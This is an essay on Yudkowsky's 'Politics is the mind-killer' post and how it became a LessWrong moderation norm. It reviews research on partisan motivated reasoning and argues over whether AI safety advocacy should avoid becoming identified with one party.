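# "Politics is the mind-killer" and warnings against politicizing AI safety

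## What the 2007 post says and how it became a slogan

"Politics is the mind-killer" is a saying among rationalists, the community that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and tries to reason with less bias. It means, roughly, that people think badly once the subject turns political. It is the title of a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 18 February 2007. Forum moderators have since cited it to keep election talk out of sight. Many people in AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control, have a related worry and warn against letting their cause become identified with one political party.

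Yudkowsky writes about AI and rationality and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the LessWrong FAQ, he and others began writing on Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new community site, which he seeded with a long run of daily posts. Those posts attracted readers who cared about both clear thinking and AI. Because the two communities have overlapped ever since, his advice about manners in discussion came to matter for AI policy.

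The phrase adapts "Fear is the mind-killer," a line from a litany in Frank Herbert's science-fiction novel *Dune* (1965). Characters recite the litany to steady themselves before facing something they fear, but many people who later repeated Yudkowsky's version took it as a reason to avoid politics.

### The argument of the post

*Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) opens by arguing that people evolved in an environment where politics determined who lived, who mated, and who had wealth and allies. Being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed, and Yudkowsky says that someone who argues about the minimum wage today is acting on instincts from that environment. He calls the evolutionary reasons obvious and cites no studies, and at least one reader asked for citations in the comments. The explanation is plausible, but if lives depended on politics, selection might equally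 have favoured people who judged political situations accurately. Experiments on motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, are a much better test of whether politics harms thought.

Yudkowsky then writes that arguments are soldiers, the post's most quoted image after its title. A person who has picked a side feels bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, because conceding a point feels like stabbing one's own troops in the back. This is a mistake about how evidence works, since a bad argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. Someone can favour a higher minimum wage and still think that a particular study supporting it is poor. A person who treats arguments as soldiers judges the study only by which side it helps.

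LessWrong's *arguments as soldiers* page treats the image as a version of an older metaphor, that argument is war, and adds that adversarial debate is at the core of much of politics, law and academia. This complicates Yudkowsky's complaint, since a courtroom works tolerably well with advocates who each defend one side. But in a courtroom someone else does the judging, and his complaint applies to people who act as advocates when they need to judge for themselves.

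He therefore advises writers to avoid examples from contemporary politics when making a point about science or rationality. If the point is itself about politics, he suggests using an old example, such as Louis XVI during the French Revolution.

### Nixon and the conflicting rules

The post's worked example comes from nonmonotonic reasoning, a branch of AI research that studies reasoning in which new information can force someone to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Everyday rules of thumb work this way. Most people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then take it back when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. In standard deductive logic, adding a premise never overturns a conclusion that followed from the earlier ones.

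A harder case, which Yudkowsky calls a standard problem in the field, concerns Richard Nixon. The premises are that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist?

Taken as laws without exceptions, these premises contradict each other. Researchers get further by reading them as defaults, rules that hold unless something blocks them. In one common notation the two rules are:

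- Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)
- Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

If the part before the colon is known, and the part between the colon and the slash is consistent with everything concluded so far, the reasoner may add the part after the slash. A reasoner that applies the Quaker rule to Nixon first concludes that he is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. Starting with the Republican rule leads to the opposite conclusion and blocks the Quaker rule. Each result is consistent, and nothing in the premises favours either. In the penguin case, the more specific rule wins because penguins are a kind of bird, but Quakers are not a kind of Republican, nor Republicans a kind of Quaker. A cautious system therefore concludes nothing about Nixon's pacifism, while a bolder one picks an answer that it can later drop.

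A problem with the same structure can be posed without a president. Suppose that cafés on the market square open on Sundays, that the Moretti family's businesses close on Sundays, and that the Morettis own a café on the square. A student can see at once that these premises don't settle whether the café is open this Sunday.

The Nixon version brings in a political dispute. During the Vietnam War, Nixon's opponents cited his Quaker background as proof of hypocrisy, so the textbook example repeats an old attack, whether or not its inventor meant it to. Yudkowsky suspects that the inventor did, and he asks whether the point was to make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He has no evidence about the motive, and one commenter reasonably doubted that many Republicans would mind hearing that they are not pacifists. Another replied that an example can distract without insulting anybody, which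 seems right. The example also has a simpler teaching flaw, because students who answer from what they know about the real Nixon will miss the lesson that the premises do not settle whether he was a pacifist.

### Blue, Green and what the post leaves open

Yudkowsky writes that scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can turn into "slogan-chanting zombies" when an issue has a Blue or a Green position. The colours come from another of his early posts, *A Fable of Science and Politics*. The Blues and Greens were supporters of rival chariot-racing teams in the Roman Empire, and they murdered one another in ambushes and riots. Yudkowsky quotes the historian Procopius, who wrote that the hostility had no cause and divided even brothers. The fable then imagines an underground society, still split into Blues and Greens, in which the colour of the sky has become a political issue. Rationalists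 began using the colours as names for any pair of parties, which lets writers discuss partisanship without naming a party that some readers vote for.

Yudkowsky does not quite manage this in the post itself. His examples include the minimum wage, Nixon and attempts to ban evolution from school curricula, and he added a footnote saying he was neither a Republican nor a Democrat.

He also limits his claim in ways that were lost when it became a slogan. Politics, he writes, is an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality, but a terrible one in which to learn or discuss rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. He says he is not asking anyone to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. He says a writer whose topic is the teaching of evolution should go ahead, but should not blame the whole Republican Party,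 since some readers may be Republicans who blame a few rogues. He adds that this applies whether or not the party really is at fault.

That last remark is somewhat suspect, because an author whose subject is true belief is asking writers to protect the group's health by leaving out something that may be true. But the request covers only gratuitous jabs and is far from a ban on politics.

### "Hard mode"

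Most people encountered the phrase without reading the post. In *Politics is hard mode* (2014), LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger proposed replacing the phrase, and he based his case on a complaint that Miri Mogilevsky had made on Facebook. Mogilevsky thought the original article raised good points, but she disliked the eye-rolling way people recited its title at her in comment threads, as if she were "an errant child".

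She also had substantive objections. She argued that tribal behaviour occurs everywhere, citing psychologists who were then accusing each other of bullying and witch-hunts over failed replications. She added that "politics" is a very broad word. Many people would call a woman's account of attending mostly male gatherings political, yet the groups concerned could learn from it. And the exception for discussants who are already rational covers nobody, so under a strict reading each person would have to think about politics alone, without the people best placed to help.

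Bensinger also argued that a rule against politics can be unfair. People tend to regard the status quo as apolitical and objections to it as political, so the rule will fall mostly on those who object, even when the moderators mean to be neutral. His example was a set of anonymous stories from women in the community, some of whom had been attacked or made to feel unsafe. If such stories are off-limits because they touch on gender, members may conclude that they cannot report a harmful norm at a meet-up.

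Yudkowsky replied in the same Facebook thread that problems a local group can fix were exempt, and that in many places where he had said "politics" he could have said "national politics as seen on TV". He also gave a reason that does not appear in the 2007 post, which is that large communities are hard for one person to influence and Robin Hanson's advice to tug the rope sideways applies.

Hanson, an economist, was the other main contributor to Overcoming Bias. His post *Policy Tug-O-War*, which the economics site Econlib (2007) was discussing in May 2007, describes every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Public debate takes place along a handful of them, such as more or less tax, or more or less regulation. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension accounts for 85% of the variation in votes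 in the US Congress. He compares debate along these few dimensions to a tug-of-war between two large teams. One more person adds almost nothing to either side, and has little reason to think they know better than everyone else which way the rope should go. Hanson recommends pulling the rope sideways instead, because few people will bother to resist. On taxes, this could mean keeping the overall rate and the share that the rich pay unchanged, and asking whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income. He admits that such proposals attract little attention and that both teams may suspect anyone who makes them of disloyalty.

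Bensinger thought that the clarification did not solve the main problem, since a local quarrel can polarize a group just as a national one can. He proposed the term "hard mode", which video-gamers use for a difficult setting. It presents the danger as a matter of degree and prompts people to ask whom politics is hard for. It is also less useful as an insult. People notice bias in others faster than in themselves, so they mostly apply a word like "mindkilled" to other people.

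The best reply came from Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote that the natural response to "X is hard mode" is "Bring it on!" But someone who fails at politics, unlike someone who fails at a hard video game, can go a lifetime without noticing, convinced that everyone else is wrong.

He also argued that politics crowds out other subjects, citing median page views for each type of post on his own blog in 2014. Posts on charity and statistics had the fewest views, with transhumanism and rationality slightly higher. Politics led a cluster of subjects at around 3,000. Posts on race and gender reached 8,000, and those he had tagged as things he would regret writing, mostly political rants, reached 16,000, about five times the median for rationality. He concluded that LessWrong was "massively at risk of falling in love with politics" and would be doomed once it relaxed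 the taboo.

The numbers only partly support his claim. Posts he filed simply under politics did not get many more views than posts on rationality; the large audiences were for race, gender and rants. Page views on one man's blog also reflect how widely outsiders shared a post, which is different from what a forum's members choose to discuss. Still, the gap between 16,000 and 3,000 views is large, and it suggests that writers who want readers will be regularly tempted to write about contentious topics.

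### From slogan to forum rules

Something like Alexander's worry became site policy. When a new team relaunched LessWrong in 2017, its *frontpage posting and commenting guidelines* asked members to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page. The guidelines explained that such topics spread fast and dominate discussion, stir emotions that make it harder for people to agree, and often come up because of passing news. They also quoted Yudkowsky's line that politics is a terrible domain for learning rationality, without his exception for people who are already rational. Members could write what they liked on personal blogs hosted by the site, which LessWrong's *1/9/2018 Update* (2018) described as a place for subjects, including politics, that should not be the first thing new users see.

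LessWrong's moderators went further before the 2020 US presidential election. In their *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, dated 29 January 2020, they warned that they might hide posts about the election from the home page and the feed of recent discussion. They gave three reasons. The first was Yudkowsky's, that political examples make an abstract point harder to discuss. The second was that political discussion gradually attracts people who care less about rationality. If a forum's core cares only about rationality, and newcomers who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics start discussing politics with each other, they attract people for whom the split is 60 to 40, and so on. The third was that members who came to get away from politics, or who fear for their reputations, leave. The moderators also conceded that the 2007 post had turned into a norm "a bit more expansive than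 the original post suggests". Commenters remembered that norm differently. One recalled a ban during the previous election, while another recalled only an unspoken custom that people followed voluntarily.

Raemon, one of the site's moderators, explained how the post became a slogan in *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021). Raemon wrote that the original gave several pieces of advice, but people remembered the title and passed it on to friends, and some heard it as "politics == boo". Raemon reprinted the whole post under a heading that stated one of its recommendations. A commenter suggested that the slogan also succeeded because it was a polite way to tell a particular person that they were not ready to discuss politics.

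The moderators made an exception to the rule during the pandemic. In his weekly Covid updates, which were opinionated and openly political, Zvi Mowshowitz called for the end of the World Health Organization and insulted the mayor of New York. The moderators put the updates on the front page because they thought members badly needed good information, and they admitted under Raemon's post that the updates broke the guidelines. One reader answered that the rules seemed to bind everybody "except the gold-star club members". The complaint was fair, and it was similar to Bensinger's earlier complaint that a rule against politics depends on somebody's sense of what counts as political.

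Partly for that reason, some moderators came to prefer judging posts by whether they would still matter in years to come. As of September 2026, LessWrong's FAQ requires front-page posts to be relevant to the site's main interests, to be timeless, and to try to explain rather than persuade. Divisive topics generally stay on personal blogs. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good. Under a notice for a presidential election season, the forum similarly keeps certain kinds of political post off its homepage, but bans nothing for being political.

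In *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?"* (January 2026), Raemon and a co-author asked LessWrong readers how to measure whether President Trump's use of executive power was out of the ordinary. One reader objected to any explicitly political post on the site, then decided this was an overreaction. Another remarked that partisans always believe their enemies are bad enough to justify suspending the norms. Raemon replied that the 2007 post had warned only against unnecessary political examples. Under the wider norm, Raemon added, members still thought about politics but had moved the conversation into private channels, which in Raemon's experience were worse filter bubbles than LessWrong. When the conversation resurfaced in public, it rested on assumptions that other readers had never had a chance to question.

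### Two claims under one phrase

In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky writes only about how people think and talk, and he claims that political framing makes them reason worse. When people in AI safety warn against politicization, they often mean that a cause associated with one party will meet opposition from the other and so fail. Yudkowsky does not make that strategic claim in the post. He comes nearest when he worries about putting off Republican readers, but there he fears losing an audience, not a law or a vote. Hanson's rope metaphor is closer because it is about changing policy, though his point is that the main ropes barely move for anyone, whichever team they join.

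Either claim could be true without the other. A campaign could reason well and still lose because half the legislature regards it as the enemy's project, or reason badly and win by attaching itself to the party in power. Experiments on judgement bear on the epistemic claim, while polls, laws and election results bear on the strategic one. The remedies also differ. Someone worried about bad reasoning can change the examples or the subject, but someone worried about losing one party's votes has to find allies in that party, which means doing more politics.

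## Experiments on whether partisanship damages reasoning

Yudkowsky cited no experiments in 2007, although political scientists and psychologists had already tested whether people treat arguments as soldiers, and some well-known results supported him. The full claim that politics damages reasoning is harder to test. Supporting it requires showing that people do worse on a political problem than on a matching problem with no politics in it.

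### How people treat arguments they dislike

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, came close to directly testing the image of arguments as soldiers. They recruited political science students at Stony Brook University, 126 for one experiment and 136 for another, and measured their attitudes to gun control and affirmative action. Each student then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from real lobby groups and party platforms and edited them to similar length and difficulty. They told the students to put their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

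The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge subtracted each student's total rating of the con arguments from their total rating of the pro arguments, rescaled both this balance and the student's attitude to run from 0 to 1, and calculated how steeply the balance rose with attitude. The slope would have been about zero if the students had ignored their own views. It was between 0.33 and 0.47 across the two issues and two experiments, so the balances of the firmest supporters and the firmest opponents differed by a third to nearly half of the scale.

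Students with strong views or a lot of political knowledge also spent four to seven seconds longer on unwelcome arguments than on welcome ones. When Taber and Lodge asked for their thoughts, students commented more on the unwelcome arguments, and almost all of those comments were hostile. In a separate task, students could open eight of sixteen arguments after seeing only who had made them, and the most knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time. After reading a balanced set of arguments, the most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme on affirmative action, while the least knowledgeable third became more extreme in only one of four comparisons.

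Even combining the two experiments, each of those thirds contained only about forty students per issue, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by roughly two to one in the first experiment and three to one in the second. A more serious limitation is that both issues were political. The results are good evidence that people treat arguments as soldiers, but they don't show that politics is worse in this respect than any other subject people care about. Taber and Lodge begin by remarking that physicists and psychologists pick apart unwelcome findings in much the same way.

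### Party labels and policy content

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand. Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), tested how much such cues matter by giving psychology students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan. He chose students who were strongly partisan and had firm views on welfare. The generous version of the plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition, for up to eight years. The harsh version paid $250 a month and stopped for good after eighteen months. Some students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and for the others Cohen swapped the parties. The 72 students whose answers he analysed gave these average ratings, where 1 is extremely opposed and 7 extremely in favour:

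| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh plan from their own party to a generous one from the Republicans, and conservatives preferred a generous plan from their own party to a harsh one from the Democrats. Party support had a similar effect on both groups, at 2.3 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives.

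The students judged the plans by their content when they saw no party labels. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no label rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh plan 3.31. Liberals who saw labels rated the Democrats' harsh plan 5.00 and the Republicans' generous plan 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed the label as much as the others did. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result, because conservatives in a third experiment remembered about as many details whether or not they saw labels. Yet when Cohen asked students what had shaped their opinion, they put the details of the plan near the top and the views of Democrats and Republicans at or near the bottom.

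These were small groups of committed partisans, and the labels came with invented quotations from politicians, which alone may have persuaded some students. Cohen checked this by showing 29 more liberals the generous plan without quotations. Those told that Democrats opposed it rated it 4.07 on average, compared with 5.20 among those who saw no label, so the label alone still lowered ratings by about a point.

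Following a party can be reasonable. A voter who shares a party's aims and has little time can learn something from seeing that nearly all its representatives support a bill. The students' belief that they had worked out their opinions for themselves is harder to defend, since people who don't notice a party's influence are unlikely to correct for it.

Giving people better information may reduce partisan bias more than urging them to think harder or be fair. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but that encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. Taber and Lodge's appeals for fairness had not removed bias either. But Cohen's students had plenty of detail about the welfare plan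 and still followed their party, so information evidently does not always work.

Cohen expected party cues to matter most when a policy's merits are ambiguous and its moral meaning is unsettled, and least on subjects such as abortion. AI regulation is new and technical, so it looks like a case where party cues would matter, but neither Cohen nor McKay tested it.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

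Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, included the non-political comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional study and asked what it showed. Some people read about a new cream for skin rashes. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reused the problem with the same numbers:

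| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 (about 75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 people (about 84%) who did not use it. The groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between proportions. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that the cream would seem to work if people only compared 223 with 107, or with the 75 who used the cream and did not get better, and 59% of participants got the problem wrong.

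Another group saw the same table with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped. For the remaining participants, the rows were cities with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. The ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. On the skin-cream problem, more numerate people did better and party made no meaningful difference. On the gun problem, people did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues estimated that, among people who got seven numeracy questions right, those whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose politics conflicted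 with it. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points.

Their explanation is that careful arithmetic takes effort, and people make the effort when their first impression is unwelcome. A numerate Democrat who glances at the table and thinks the ban increased crime will check the numbers and find the mistake. If the table seems at first to show that the ban reduced crime, the same person won't check. People with weaker math skills have less to gain from checking.

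Yudkowsky made an exception for discussions in which everyone is already rational, but if skill with evidence makes partisanship worse, a forum of skilled reasoners might need the rule more than others do. Numeracy is only one part of rationality, though, and the original evidence for the finding was weak. The extra 20 points of polarization had a margin of error of 16 points. Only about a tenth of participants, roughly 110 people, scored seven or more on the numeracy test, and they were spread over four versions of the problem.

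### What survived replication

Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce the extra polarization among numerate people. Persson and colleagues (2021) put their plan on record beforehand (preregistration) and repeated the study with 3,000 participants. According to Yu and Opfer, Persson's team found no general tendency for political differences to grow with numeracy.

Kahan and Peters had argued that such failures might come from small samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed this objection with a preregistered test on 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel. They had first confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Each participant saw the table as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police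 accountability or taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was even smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points).

Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among earlier replications. In one of the failures, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. Another was Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), which did find motivated reasoning in general. When participants had to consider competing readings of the data before answering, the more numerate were better at choosing a correct reading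 that contradicted their beliefs. Linköping University (2019) reported that Thérese Lind and her colleagues likewise found analytical people less prone to motivated reasoning. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, by contrast, could not settle whether numeracy changes how far people favour their own side.

Partisan bias in reading data seems real but moderate, and it seems doubtful that the bias is worst among clever people. Intelligence does not remove it, but Stagnaro and colleagues' results give no reason to think that skilled reasoners would be better off ignorant.

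A partisan gap also doesn't establish the general loss of accuracy that the epistemic claim predicts, because people might read welcome data better than neutral data and unwelcome data worse, with no change on average. Stagnaro and colleagues could not test for a general loss because they used no neutral topic. Kahan and colleagues compared a neutral problem about skin cream with a political one about guns. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% solved the skin-cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people recruited online and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two topics. But their participants were right only about half the time on either topic, which is no better than guessing, so politics could not have lowered their accuracy much further.

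Much of the difficulty in this task is unrelated to politics. When Yu and Opfer showed the proportions as shaded lines instead of a table, accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The lines helped about as much when the problem was about guns as when it was about skin cream.

### Prior beliefs

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic objection to this line of research. People on different sides usually start with different beliefs about the facts, and even someone with no stake in the outcome may reasonably judge new evidence by what they already believe.

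Suppose that half of all studies of gun bans are sound and half are worthless, and that readers cannot tell which is which. Sound studies are right 90% of the time, and worthless ones are right half the time. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that bans reduce crime, while Ben puts it at 20%. Both read a new study that concludes bans reduce crime.

By Anna's lights, a sound study had a good chance of reaching that conclusion:

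0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A worthless study had a chance of 0.5. She should therefore put the probability that this study is sound at 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. Ben does the same sum with his own beliefs:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Ben's answer is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. Anna thinks the study is probably good and Ben thinks it is probably bad, though neither cares which answer is true. An experimenter who saw only their ratings might accuse both of motivated reasoning.

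The objection weakens the evidence from Taber and Lodge's argument ratings, but it explains their finding on polarization less well. After reading the study, Anna and Ben should both become more confident that bans work, Anna going from 80% to about 90% and Ben from 20% to about 37%. A second, independent study with the opposite result would return both to their original confidence. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students moved further apart after reading a balanced set of arguments. This simple model cannot produce that result without bias, though more elaborate models can, for instance if readers also learn which sources to distrust.

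Prior beliefs could also affect how people answer the table problem, even though the correct answer depends only on the numbers. A bookkeeper adds up a column again if the total looks implausible, and accepts the total if it looks plausible. This is a sensible use of limited time, and it catches more of the errors that lead to unexpected totals than of those that lead to expected ones.

Researchers who measured prior beliefs disagree about whether political identity matters in its own right. Stagnaro and colleagues found that controlling for beliefs about the topic reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, while the beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. Yu and Opfer found that numeracy widened the gap between people with different prior opinions, but not reliably the gap between parties. It widened the gap between prior opinions even for the skin cream,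 which is not a partisan topic. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and politics was only weakly related to opinions about gun control among their participants. Stagnaro and colleagues had a larger and more representative sample, so their result deserves more weight, and identity probably does matter in its own right.

Yudkowsky's advice to use examples like Louis XVI makes sense whether party identity or prior beliefs bias reasoning, because most readers have neither a party nor many firm beliefs at stake in that case. The distinction matters more for AI safety. Attaching the cause to a party could by itself make people reason worse about it if identity biases reasoning, but not if only prior beliefs do.

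### From the laboratory to forums and movements

None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's evolutionary story, and Kahan and colleagues offer an explanation that does not need it. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but someone whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust, or even work. People therefore have good reason to agree with their group whether or not their ancestors faced death for disagreeing. Kahan and colleagues add that few factual questions become signs of group membership in this way, and that the American public is not divided over, for example, whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

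The participants also worked alone, for ten minutes to an hour. LessWrong's moderators were worried about a much slower process, in which a forum fills up with people who care more about politics than about rationality. Discussion could also make people reason better. Ballarini and Sloman had to force their participants to consider a rival interpretation, which an opponent on a forum will usually supply. But forum members, unlike anonymous participants, can lose standing by conceding a point.

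Cohen's results come closest to the strategic claim, since they suggest that committed supporters will turn against a proposal once their party opposes it. But the students in his experiments read that nearly all of a party's representatives had already taken a side. He did not study the politicians, donors and campaigners who influence whether a party adopts or rejects a cause.

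## The argument over keeping AI safety out of party politics

People who warn against politicizing AI safety want to keep either party from taking a stand against it. Their argument has three premises. Advanced AI will stay dangerous for a long time, so laws about it have to survive changes of government. In the United States, each of the two main parties governs some of the time. And a party that has made opposition to a cause part of its identity will repeal or weaken that cause's laws once it can. If all three are true, winning over one party completely does little good when it means losing the other.

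The premise about party identity is the most open to doubt, and its supporters often cite gun control. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can run a policy area quietly for years, until a disaster, scandal or social movement pulls it into open party conflict and large changes follow. Officials and experts treated American gun policy mostly as crime prevention until 1977, when the National Rifle Association, at a convention in Cincinnati, shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. Some states have since dropped the permit requirement for carrying a gun, and others have passed red-flag laws, which let courts take guns from people who seem dangerous.

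Yet supporters of both parties still largely agree on some rules, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. A party hostile to AI safety would probably accept some regulation too, so the damage from politicization would depend on how much regulation the world needs. A hostile party might accept a requirement that companies report accidents, but not an international treaty, which 34 senators can block because the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote.

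People who warn against politicizing AI safety most often take the protection of the ozone layer as their model, because the damage was plain and industry helped to work out the solution. They would brief both parties every year, give journalists of different leanings early access to findings, and have AI companies report incidents to a confidential database like aviation's. They would also stay courteous towards AI ethics but separate from it, since many people place that field, which studies harms such as biased software, on the left. Most of these measures would help the parties agree on the facts, but a party can accept the facts and still reject a rule because of its cost. The makers of ozone-destroying chemicals had substitutes to sell, while a company that has to stop training its most powerful models has no obvious substitute.

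### What happened to climate change

Climate change is the usual cautionary tale. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) reports that Republicans and Democrats responded to the issue in similar ways when it first drew political attention about thirty years earlier. Their later split is often attributed to industry funding. The literature review *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism* traces denial from conservative organizations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century to social media.

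Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, conclude instead that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly because they kept hearing Democrats support the science. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to track news content over the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the cues that party leaders gave in the news, and the cues from Democrats mattered most. They also tested party cues in an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online, which gives better evidence of cause than the polls do.

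The polls can't fully separate this explanation from the one about industry, because Democrats are likely to talk about climate most when a bill is before Congress, which is also when opponents are likely to campaign hardest. A short experiment also can't show what decades of news did. Both explanations may well be right, since people who already distrust the politicians defending the science are more likely to believe an industry that calls it doubtful. *From Doubt to Distrust* calls the story of manufactured doubt incomplete. In a reply to the two researchers, the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* says that attitudes also depend on people's experience, worldview and group identity, and that human psychology is poorly suited to dispersed threats such as climate change.

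Backlash can also help a cause. *Backlash or reinforcement?* examined American opinion around Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and found that belief in climate change grew stronger among Democrats and independents, while Republicans' beliefs hardly changed. A president who opposes a cause may therefore increase support for it, though the new supporters won't help much if his party controls the government.

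AI has much in common with climate change. It is technical, the proposed remedies would cost rich companies money, and regulation and international coordination sound left-wing. The control of superhuman AI is also among the hardest subjects for most voters to understand. Guber (2021), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, points out that voters rely on shortcuts such as party cues when they find a subject too difficult, and may then follow those cues with little regard for accuracy.

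But a split is not inevitable. One LessWrong commenter noted that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly divided over climate action, so even climate change does not separate left from right everywhere. Concern about AI already has Republican spokesmen, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. If Merkley and Stecula are right, these spokesmen matter a great deal. The AI safety movement cannot stop Democrats from taking up its cause, but it can help make sure voters also hear about it from Republicans.

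### Avoiding a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) accepts that AI safety is political, since the movement asks governments to control exports, impose liability on rich companies and sign treaties. The essay objects only to "hobby politics", meaning opinions on anything else. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and goes on television to warn people, but keeps posting about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct, the public will wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay proposes that safety organizations take no position on other subjects, that prominent people in the movement keep their pet causes to themselves, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

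The author thinks climate activists lost Republicans by taking up every other left-wing cause, but gives no evidence, and Merkley and Stecula's results suggest a different problem. The cues they measured came from politicians talking about climate change itself, the kind of politics the essay says a movement cannot avoid. Staying silent on unrelated issues such as zoning would have done little to change those cues. Such silence would still be easy for most people, and it removes an excuse for ignoring them. Max Winga goes further and blames experts who strayed into partisan politics for the US Department of War's attacks on the AI company Anthropic as "woke". His claim is hard to establish, because officials can use the word against any company that gets in their way, however careful its experts have been.

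Some readers rejected the distinction. One wrote that many people in AI safety see their various causes as parts of a single problem, such as a general failure to coordinate. Someone who believes this will not see housing policy as a hobby. The author could reply that the public will still see it as one, and that the advice is about how the public reacts.

### What silence costs

Some effective altruists think nonpartisan habits have made their movement worse at understanding politics. They argue that the US government probably affects the movement's causes more than any other actor, but members rarely discuss it in public, so they take political events less seriously than they should and leave research undone.

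Their main example is the 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which surprised most of a movement that had worked on global health for years. In about September 2024, one member had spent an hour or two estimating that a Harris presidency would mean roughly $16 billion more in aid over a full term. This member had not foreseen the specific cuts and admitted that foreseeing them might have changed little, though better plans might have kept more of the US programme against HIV running. Others doubted that the movement could have affected the election at all and thought that trying would have antagonized Trump.

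People who make this argument still advise most members to stay nonpartisan, but want a few to analyse politics openly, speaking only for themselves. That seems sensible, but a reader of *EAs shouldn't talk about most politics* worried that even partial silence rules out the better but harder goal of a movement that outsiders see as politically diverse and well versed in both parties.

In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025), LessWrong moderator Raemon discusses the problem of people who do act politically. The post explains how politics damages judgement more specifically than Yudkowsky's 2007 post did, and without relying on ancestral instincts. Raemon writes that much of the world runs on unspoken agreements to recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. The people who know whether a politician keeps promises are often colleagues inside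 such an alliance, and they may fear revenge if they talk. Campaigners who depend on these alliances then pressure everyone around them not to question the story.

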